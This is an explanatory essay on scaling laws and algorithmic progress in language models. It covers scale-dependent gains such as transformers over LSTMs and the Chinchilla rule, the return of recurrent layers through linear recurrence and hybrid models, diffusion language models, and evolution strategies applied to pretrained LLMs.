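If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. In the example they differ, and the gain grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^16 FLOP the gain is 0.03, so B needs 34 times as much compute as A to do equally well. At 10^24 FLOP it is 30, so B needs a thirtieth as much compute as A.

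Pass-or-fail tests can make a trailing method look even worse than its loss does. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* explains that if a task has r steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, it completes the whole task with probability q^r. On a ten-step task, a model that gets half the steps right succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and one that gets 90% right succeeds about a third of the time. A method could improve steadily from 50% to 90% per step while its score stayed close to zero for much of the way.

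### A rule that failed only at scale

In the best-documented case of small tests hiding a difference, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of training text only as C^0.27. By that rule, a company with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that both should grow at about the same rate.

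Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much less efficient the older rule would be if the Chinchilla formula is correct. By their equation, the two rules are almost equally efficient at 10^19 FLOP, but the newer rule is 1.2 times as efficient at 10^20, 3.7 times at 1.3×10^22 and about 46 times at 10^25. Someone who compared them only on small models would have correctly reported that the choice hardly mattered at that scale.

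Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the models, a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, and the way Kaplan's group counted parameters. The group had left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a large one. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports an exponent for the best model size of 0.75 without embeddings and 0.56 with them, for the same models trained on the same data. Changing only how parameters were counted reproduced nearly the whole disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla.

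### The transformer's growing lead

A change of design can also produce a lead that grows with compute. The main evidence comes from transformers replacing LSTMs. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. They were a leading design for language until transformers arrived in 2017.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used the records of 230 published models to produce the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain that estimate. Their ablations, which removed one improvement at a time, used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3.

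The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalising the signals before each block of calculations instead of after it. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, gave a 1.67-fold gain. Rotary position encodings gave a gain of 1.44-fold, and SwiGLU, a newer activation function, 1.17-fold. The schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

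These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate figures, including the one for the change from an LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. Even after they added estimates from other studies for better data, better tokens and the mixture-of-experts design, the total improvement at this scale was about 76-fold.

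They then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of weight adjustments, separately for each design. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Reversing four later improvements to the transformer gave an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements barely changed it.

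The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted curves put the gap at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Extending them to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. The Chinchilla rule multiplies this gain by 3.7, and all the improvements that don't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large as this reconstruction. On a logarithmic scale, the new architecture and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

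Small groups have gained much less from better algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total algorithmic gain at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware over ten years. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. They considered a series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts, which they treat as twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale. The efficiency of that series appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant when measured against an ordinary transformer.

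Kaplan and colleagues had already found a likely reason for the transformer's better slope. In their tests, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. An LSTM keeps only a running summary of the earlier text, a weakness that researchers later partly fixed.

The transformer was ahead at every scale tested, and its advantage grew with scale, so it does not prove that a method can lose small tests and win large ones. The fitted curves do cross, but at about 10^13 FLOP, a thousand times below the range used for the fit. The contest between neural networks and support vector machines in image recognition comes closer to a true reversal.

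Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods hurt performance at small scale but help at large scale. They warn that a limit on compute would then prevent people from discovering such methods as well as from using them. This follows from the mathematics, but they don't give an example.

### How reliable are the slopes?

The largest transformers in the experiment took roughly 2×10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual formula, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Most of the gain still depended on scale, but the figure of 3,360 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

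Their statistical margins are much narrower, at most 0.001 on each exponent, but they leave out the effect of tuning. Switching off dropout in one small LSTM lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and there may be other settings nobody has tried. The LSTMs also learned from corrections that reached back only 32 tokens, which may have handicapped them. But the passages were only 128 tokens long, which should favour an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues admit that they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs and that a thorough search for settings at every size might narrow the gap. Transformers have had years of that attention. Dormant methods usually enter such comparisons with worse settings because they have been neglected.

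Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) show this within the transformer family in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. One of their designs adds a simple operation that normalises the signal partway through the network and mixes an earlier signal back in. The design had a better scaling exponent than a standard transformer when its settings were tuned for it, but not when it used the standard transformer's settings.

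Chen and colleagues' main result also contradicts the common view that changing a network's architecture shifts the curve of loss against compute without changing its slope. They trained a model that gains extra layers partway through training. It was 1.30 times as efficient as a standard transformer at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 times as efficient at 10^20. They then trained a model with eight times the largest compute used to fit the curve, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. This is a stronger check than Gundlach's group could run, though the effect is modest. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold efficiency gain at 10^25 FLOP.

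Evidence also supports the common view. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers, and they found the same when they compared two optimizers. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the better optimizers kept a roughly constant advantage as compute grew. Its results fit a sum of two power laws, one with an exponent of about 0.21 that dominates in small runs and one with an exponent of about 0.03 that dominates in large runs. If that pattern is general, a slope measured in small runs may not hold in larger ones, even for a single method.

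Outside language, *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a design with a training exponent 1.39 times that of its predecessor. At that ratio, matching each tenfold increase in the new design's compute would take about a 25-fold increase in the old one's. So exponents can differ, but most changes to a method don't seem to alter them much.

Mixture of experts is a disputed case. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates can hardly both be right, but either would mean that Gundlach and colleagues understated how much of the progress depends on scale.

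Even a good formula can give an estimate of the crossover that is far off. *Skaling* (2026) tested how well scaling laws fitted to low-compute training runs predict the results of 112 high-compute ones. For runs with a near-optimal balance of parameters and text, a Chinchilla-type law was off by 3.47% on average. That is accurate enough for planning a training run, but in the invented example, an error of that size in one method's reducible loss would move the crossover about threefold if the exponents differ by 0.03, and about 30-fold if they differ by 0.01.

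### Was the progress there to explain?

The 22,000-fold estimate is open to question. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A company with better methods might use less data because it is already ahead. A statistical fit across companies would then underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

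There is some evidence of this. The exponent for data was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, this gap means the fit overstates the yearly rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also run the other way if companies with the best methods also collect the most data. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% or 16.5%, depending on which pattern he assumed. If the original estimate is too high, the missing factor of 6.5 may not reflect any undiscovered improvement.

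In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead attribute most of the gains to data. They combined model designs and training recipes from different years with public text collections from different years, then scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, changes in data between 2019 and 2025 gave a 12.0-fold gain and changes in the models a 3.7-fold gain. The product of these gains is about 44, but Patel and Han's yearly figure for both together implies only about a 15-fold gain over the six years, so here too the separate gains overstate the total.

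This conflicts less with the work of Gundlach's group than the title suggests. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to that architecture, which is the architectural change that matters most in the Gundlach group's account. Both groups find that later refinements to the transformer saved only modest amounts of compute in small models. Patel and Han also think those refinements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure.

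The data gains may shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully filtered text, while large models can tolerate more low-quality text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study that Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, filtering is the opposite of method B in the example, because it wins small tests and loses large ones. A laboratory that relied on small experiments could then keep a technique like filtering and reject one like method B, and both choices would be mistakes at large scale.

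### What it took to find past improvements

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some evidence that the best methods can be shown to work without enormous experiments. If they couldn't, a small group would have little hope of reviving one. The paper lists 36 innovations used in training two openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

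All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. The H100 server in the table above could run them in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible computation, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and so don't require a full training run to check. Barnett estimates that about half the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips.

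Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than computing performance per dollar. Several of DeepSeek's recent changes took more than 10^23 FLOP each. The Chinchilla experiments did too, using about 2,600 times as much compute as the development of the transformer. That fits the history of Kaplan's rule, since researchers could hardly have measured a difference that is almost absent at 10^19 FLOP without using far more compute. But some of the increase may be due to researchers having larger machines, and Barnett thinks they could manage with less if they had to.

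Barnett's figures cover only the published experiments, leaving out failed attempts, earlier work that the innovation built on, and later tests that confirmed it at scale. A more serious problem for dormant paths is that his list contains only methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. A method that pulls ahead only at scales larger than anyone could test would not have been adopted, so it could not appear in the list. His evidence shows that many good ideas took little compute to find, but it cannot show how many others people missed because finding them required more.

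Forethought argues, more hopefully, that noticing the better method takes less skill the further compute grows past the crossover. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. In the invented example, B is 30 times as efficient as A at 10^24 FLOP, so a clumsy version of B that wasted nine-tenths of its compute would still be three times as efficient as A.

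Testing such a method at large scale is expensive, however. One run at 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time at the same 40% of peak speed, which is a lot to spend on a method that has lost every test so far. A group with less money can train several small models of different sizes with each method and compare how quickly each improves with scale, provided it tunes the neglected method as carefully as its rival.

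## Algorithmic fixes and the return of recurrent networks

After 2017, transformers displaced LSTMs and other recurrent networks in language processing. By 2026, recurrent layers had returned and made up about three-quarters of the layers in some of the largest openly available language models. They returned because researchers changed the recurrent network itself, and the central change is one line of algebra. Cheaper computing can't explain the return, because transformers gained at least as much from the same chips.

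### What a recurrent network computes

A recurrent network's running summary of the text is a list of numbers, the hidden state. At each step the network combines the previous state, h_(t−1), with the new token, x_t:

h_t = g(W · x_t + U · h_(t−1))

W and U are tables of weights, and g is a curved function such as the S-shaped ones in early image networks. The state is the same size after ten thousand tokens as after ten, so each new token takes the same amount of computation.

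In training, every token acts as another layer, so recurrent networks suffer badly from vanishing gradients. The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduces the problem with a separate cell state that changes by simple multiplication and addition:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t

The forget gate f_t, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old cell state is kept, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the new content c̃_t is added. A third gate controls how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, a correction passed back through the cell state keeps 37% of its strength over 100 steps. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014 works similarly, with two gates and a single state.

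All these gates depend on the previous hidden state as well as the new token, so what the network keeps can depend on what it already holds. This dependence is useful, but it made training slow.

### Why training left the chips idle

A conventional recurrent network computes its state after each token from its state after the previous one, so a GPU has to work through a 4,096-token passage in 4,096 consecutive steps. It can process several passages in parallel, but each step is a small calculation that leaves much of the chip idle.

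A transformer has no such chain during training. The whole passage is already known, so each layer can compare all the tokens at once. This takes more arithmetic, but of a kind that GPUs are good at. A passage of 4,096 tokens requires about 8.4 million comparisons, and one twice as long requires four times as many.

Recurrent networks needed a better memory as well as faster training, because idle hardware was only part of the LSTM's problem. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9- to 29-fold gap between LSTMs and transformers in FLOP, which doesn't count the time a chip sits idle. Even an LSTM that kept the whole chip busy would therefore have needed far more computation than a transformer to reach the same loss.

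### Making the recurrence linear

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, show how small the fix for slow training can be. They removed the previous state from the gates and from the new content, so that both depend only on the current token. Each number in the state then follows

h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t

and a program can calculate a_t and b_t for every token in advance, before it knows any of the states.

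Two steps of this kind merge into one. The first step gives a_1 · h_0 + b_1, and putting that into the second gives

h_2 = a_2 · (a_1 · h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (a_1 · a_2) · h_0 + (a_2 · b_1 + b_2)

Two consecutive steps of the linear recurrence h_t = a_t·h_{t-1} + b_t combine into a single step of the same form. The pairs (a_1, b_1) and (a_2, b_2) become (a_1·a_2, a_2·b_1 + b_2), which can merge with its neighbours in the same way. The steps can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. The steps of an ordinary LSTM don't merge like this, because each one passes the previous state through nonlinear functions, and composing those functions gives no similarly short form.

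An algorithm called a parallel scan uses this property to compute eight states in three rounds. In each round, it merges each position's pair with the pair a certain distance to the left, if there is one.

| Round | Distance to the left | Steps that position 8 now covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 to 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 to 8 |

After the third round, each position's pair covers every step from the first through its own, and applying the pairs to h_0 gives all eight states. The number of steps a pair can cover doubles each round, so 4,096 tokens take 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. The scan does more work, 17 merges here compared with eight ordinary updates, but the merges within a round are independent, so a GPU can do them at the same time.

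In the tests by Feng and colleagues, a training step for the simplified GRU took 2.72 milliseconds with 512 tokens and 3.25 with 4,096. At the longer length it was 1,324 times faster than an ordinary GRU. That figure overstates the advantage, because the group wrote both versions in plain PyTorch and did not test PyTorch's highly optimised built-in GRU. The simplified networks also needed about 88% more memory during training.

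The parts of this fix were old. Feng and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Guy Blelloch for the scan, which is older than the LSTM, and a 2018 paper by Eric Martin and Chris Cundy for the scan's use in recurrent networks. Feng and colleagues' simplified GRU is the unit from the 2018 paper without one function. The fix was therefore available about a year after the transformer, yet recurrent networks stayed out of favour for several more years. This may be because transformers were improving quickly and few people needed passages long enough for all those comparisons to become a problem.

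### What the simpler gates lose

In a single layer with simplified gates, what the network keeps or discards depends only on the current token. Feng and colleagues measured the effect with selective copying, a task in which the network must reproduce the relevant tokens and ignore the rest. Their simplified GRU scored 37.0% with one layer, 96.8% with two and 99.5% with three. The second layer receives summaries of earlier tokens, so its gates can use some of the earlier context.

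Extra layers don't restore everything. Suppose a network must report whether a light is on after a long series of switch flips. If a_t always lies between 0 and 1, as in a GRU, the old state can only fade, but an a_t of −1 reverses its sign and so records a flip. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Olmo Hybrid* with short programs that repeatedly change their variables. A linear recurrent network that allowed negative factors stayed almost perfect at every length. Without negative factors, its accuracy fell to about 21% after 64 changes. Transformers also got worse quickly as the programs grew, since a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last.

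Another approach keeps the curved functions and the old gates. *ParaRNN* (2025) treats all the states of a passage as unknowns in one large system of equations. It starts with a guess for every state, replaces the curves with straight lines near that guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan, and repeats. Three repetitions were enough throughout training. *ParaTTT* (2026) explains that the general form of this method needs a table that grows with the square of the state's size. *ParaRNN* therefore restricts the table's structure, and its networks are variants of the GRU and LSTM rather than the originals.

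Such methods reproduce a network's faults as well as its strengths. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) points out that running an LSTM faster does not help with its vanishing gradients or its difficulty retrieving facts from earlier text.

### A larger memory

In 2021 Albert Gu and colleagues introduced S4, a state-space model, which applies the mathematics of continuous-time linear systems to sequences. S4 updates its memory by the same rule for every token. Its output is therefore a weighted sum of past inputs with fixed weights, and researchers can train it like a convolutional network. But the fixed rule prevents it from keeping one token and dropping another, and it scored only 18.3% on selective copying, a task that requires this ability. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, made the update depend on the token and scored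 99.8%.

Hochreiter's group enlarged the state in xLSTM, a 2024 descendant of the LSTM. Its parallel version replaces the list of numbers with a matrix, S, so a state of 100 numbers becomes a table of 10,000. It stores a value v under a key k, both lists of numbers, by adding the product v·kᵀ to S, and retrieves the value by multiplying S by a query q. The result is exactly v if q equals k, k has length 1, and every other stored key is at right angles to k. Feng and colleagues note that the fully parallel xLSTM did about as well as versions that kept some of the old state-dependent gates, and sometimes better.

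Researchers working on transformers arrived at nearly the same layer. A transformer compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and passes the scores through the softmax, which gives the best matches most of the weight. Without the softmax, a program can add up the products of keys and values in a single running table. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that this "linear attention" is a recurrent layer whose state has d² + d numbers, where d is the length of a key. Gated DeltaNet, a recent version, also lets old content fade and erases some of what is stored under a key before writing a new value there.

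### Evidence from larger models

Feng and colleagues trained small models to predict Shakespeare's text letter by letter. The simplified GRU and LSTM reached losses of 1.548 and 1.555, compared with 1.547 for a transformer. The group could not run large tests on its older GPUs, which had 16 gigabytes of memory. Similar losses at this size are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

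*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) went much further, training 672 transformers and xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and using up to 8.5×10²² FLOP for a single run. At every compute budget, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer. The old LSTM, by contrast, had fallen further behind the transformer as compute grew.

They explain that, at the best balance of model size and training text, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters have about the same loss. But the xLSTM uses less compute to combine information across tokens, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model. The advantage therefore depends on passage length, which was 8,192 tokens in the main runs, and should shrink for shorter passages. The group also developed xLSTM, and compared it with the 2023 Llama 2 transformer design, which uses full attention in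 every layer. Newer transformers have forms of attention that need less compute.

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, had less at stake in the outcome. They started from Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. Three-quarters of its layers use sliding-window attention, which compares each token only with a few thousand recent ones. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept full attention in the rest, and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens than the transformer to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 35% fewer to reach the same loss on web text.

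They also fitted scaling laws to smaller models, with up to a billion parameters. The exponents of the transformer and the hybrid were statistically indistinguishable. With all exponents set to 0.22, the constant in the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is so low, this difference means the hybrid needs about 44% less text to bring the data term down to the same level, and the proportion saved is the same at every scale. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's projected total loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the margin of error runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The 7-billion-parameter comparison is more convincing, though it involves only one pair of models.

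In one of the headline results, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. But the hybrid used a newer technique for adapting to long passages. With the transformer's technique it scored 76.9, so the change of layers accounts for about 6 of the 14 points. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 3 points lower than the transformer.

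### Weakness in exact recall

A fixed-size memory has to lose information as the text grows. The keys in *Olmo Hybrid* are lists of 96 numbers, so at most 96 of them can be at right angles to one another. Once a matrix holds more keys than that, some must overlap, and a query can return a blend of several values. A transformer avoids this by keeping the key and value of every token, but this takes much more memory. For about 32,000 tokens, one layer of full attention stores between 128 and 512 megabytes, depending on its design, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one megabyte.

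Merrill and colleagues measured the weakness by asking models to retrieve one entry from a list of zeros and ones. The purely recurrent network got 83% right with 64 entries and 68% with 128, while guessing would get about half right. The transformer was nearly perfect and the hybrid made no mistakes. In a harder task, the model had to follow a series of changes to work out which entry to look up. The transformer and the recurrent network both got worse as the task grew, while the hybrid stayed almost perfect.

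The two kinds of layer seem to have different roles in language models too. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear-attention layers help construct the query, and softmax attention then does the lookup.

### Hybrids in use

Purely recurrent language models have stayed small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) puts Mamba and two similar designs at under 15 billion parameters. Hybrids have grown much larger. The models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters. Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.5 lists 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 attention layers.

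The largest is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers. In Kimi's published results, it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the launch announcement, Kimi (2026) concedes that K3 trails both models overall. Kimi also claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous model, but this figure includes changes to the data, the training recipe and other parts of the design, so it doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contributed.

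MiniMax, another Chinese company, dropped its hybrid design after M1, a 456-billion-parameter model that mixed linear and full attention (MiniMax, 2025). Its successor, M2, uses full attention in all 62 layers (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*). Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the company's small hybrids matched full attention on the standard tests, but at larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they could not tell whether the fix would hold in a still larger model.

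Sun also described a problem like Hooker's hardware lottery. Linear attention should take less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but the existing programs for it spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding errors and did not yet work well with prefix caching, which avoids reprocessing the earlier part of a conversation. Sun thought these problems looked solvable, and Kimi has since contributed code for prefix caching to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

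K3 is about six times the size of M1, which suggests that MiniMax's trouble was not inherent in hybrids. But the two models use different kinds of linear attention and differ in many other ways. Sparse attention, which keeps the transformer's lookup but makes only selected comparisons, competes with recurrence as a way to handle long texts with less computation. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes MiniMax's move to sparse attention, and *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1 uses a compressed form of it.

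### Does a hybrid count as a return?

To count as a return of recurrent networks, a hybrid must keep their defining feature, a fixed-size state that the network updates token by token. By this standard recurrence has returned, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba layers have such a state and make up about three-quarters of Qwen3.5 and K3. In Merrill's experiments, the hybrid could also do things that the transformer could not.

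The objection is that a hybrid as a whole lacks the feature, because its attention layers store every token. Its memory still grows with the text, though only about a quarter as fast as it would if every layer stored every token. Many of the recurrent layers also derive as much from attention as from the LSTM, and one could describe K3 as a transformer with most of its attention simplified.

Recurrence has returned mainly as a type of layer within models. Fully recurrent models have matched transformers on loss at up to 7 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that they can compete among the largest models, and their poor recall is a good reason to doubt that they would.

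### Diffusion models

Diffusion models for images returned after a similar repair. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in 2015, but other image generators gave better results. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made them competitive. A diffusion model learns to undo damage. Training mixes a clean image x_0 with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As t increases, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until only noise is left. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

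Ho and his colleagues trained the network to predict the noise and scored its predictions by unweighted squared error. The probability formula behind the 2015 method gives the steps unequal weights. Dropping those weights made training concentrate on the noisier images, where the task is harder. The team also used a U-Net, a convolutional design from medical imaging that preserves fine detail. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had reached a closely related method in 2019 from a different starting point. Compute helped too, since generating each image took 1,000 passes through the network, but rival generators could run on the same chips.

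Text has been harder, because a token can't be slightly noisy. Most diffusion language models instead hide random tokens and learn to fill them in. They can fill in several tokens at once, whereas an ordinary language model writes one at a time and leaves much of the GPU idle, as LSTMs did in training. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites open models that write about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary ones at similar accuracy, and commercial claims of up to ten times as fast.

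The drawback is the compute needed for training, which an earlier study had put at 16 times that of an ordinary model. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and got 17.8 times with a similar method. That method scores a model as if it revealed tokens in random order. Scoring the same models in the order they actually follow lowered the figure to 12.8. It fell to 7.8 with a design that writes in blocks of 32 tokens and has separate parts for reading the finished text and filling in the current block. With blocks of four tokens, it fell to 3.0.

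More compute alone won't close the rest of the gap. The diffusion model that works on the whole passage at once has a slightly larger exponent than the ordinary language model, 0.0659 versus 0.0618, but the two fitted curves would cross only near 10³⁷ FLOP, more than a billion times the compute used for Grok 4. Smaller blocks narrow the gap by making the diffusion model more like an ordinary language model, which it becomes when each block is one token. At the block sizes that use a GPU well, from 8 to 32 tokens, training still takes 4.6 to 7.8 times as much compute, so for now the method makes most sense where a company will run a model so heavily that faster writing makes up for the extra training.

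## Pretrained models and the return of evolutionary and symbolic methods

Recurrent networks came back after researchers redesigned them, but evolution strategies, a trial-and-error training method from the 1960s, returned almost unchanged. The version that now trains language models is slightly simpler than the one OpenAI tested on video games in 2017. It works because it starts from a pretrained model, a large neural network already trained on broad data, so the search has much less to find. Pretrained models have also helped two other old methods, the evolution of computer programs and the automatic search for proofs, by suggesting which program changes or proof steps to try.

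### How an evolution strategy works

An evolution strategy (ES) improves a list of numbers by trying random changes and moving towards those that helped. It borrows only variation and selection from biology, and simulating evolution itself would be a far larger undertaking. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the weights of a language model, θ. Each round has four steps:

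1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise to every weight. Copy n gets the weights θ + σ·ε_n, where ε_n is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and σ is a small constant.
2. Give every copy the same problems and record its reward, R_n.
3. Convert the rewards to z-scores: Z_n = (R_n − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its z-score, average the results and move the original weights a little way in that direction.

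As a formula, the last step is

θ_new = θ_old + α · (Z_1·ε_1 + Z_2·ε_2 + … + Z_N·ε_N) / N

where α sets the size of the move. A copy that did better than average has a positive z-score and pulls the weights towards its own noise. A copy that did worse pushes them away.

None of this needs backpropagation, so the program doesn't have to keep every layer's intermediate results in memory. The reward can be any number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Qiu's group also saves memory by storing only the starting value of the random-number generator and regenerating the noise one layer at a time.

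### Why it looked hopeless for large models

In a model with d parameters, a random change to the weights is almost at right angles to the direction in which the reward rises fastest, so nearly all of it is wasted. Averaging over N copies helps, but the weights still move about √(d/N) units in directions unrelated to the task for each unit of useful movement. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, that is about 15,000 units. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) gives the same figure for fine-tuning language models.

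Backpropagation, by contrast, calculates the right direction for every weight in a single pass. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the computation needed to search among the weights grows with the square of their number. By that rule, going from a million parameters to 7 billion would require 49 million times as much computation. Earlier ES experiments had stopped at a few million parameters. Qiu's group says they used populations of 10,000 copies or more, although *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,440 as the largest population in OpenAI's 2017 work. On either figure, a model a thousand times larger seemed to need far more copies than anyone could run.

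Qiu's group used 30. They trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared ES with two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and backpropagation makes the words of the better answers more probable.

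ES did best on all seven models. It raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better GRPO setting and 17.9 for PPO. The smallest model went from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES, while reinforcement learning never got it above 0.5%. The group used the same ES settings for every model but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

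### What pretraining supplies

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* explains that the irrelevant movement does little harm if the reward hardly changes in most directions. The benefit of a step is proportional to its useful part, while the damage comes from curvature and is proportional to the square of its useless part. Halving the step therefore halves the benefit but cuts the damage to a quarter. A small enough step increases the reward even when its useless part is thousands of times larger than its useful part.

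How small the step must be depends on how flat the surroundings are, which pretraining affects. *Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that improved versions for particular tasks are common near a large, well-pretrained model. Around small models they are so rare that only a structured method such as gradient descent, which follows the slopes that backpropagation calculates, can find them. To demonstrate this, the study used a cruder method than ES, perturbing a model at random many times, keeping the best copies and combining their answers by voting. For large current models, this was competitive with PPO, GRPO and ES.

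If that is right, larger models should need fewer copies, the opposite of what the geometry suggests. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. After 300 updates, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, by 0.005 for one with 1.5 billion and by 0.003 for one with 3 billion. The trend fits the prediction, though it comes from only three model sizes in one family.

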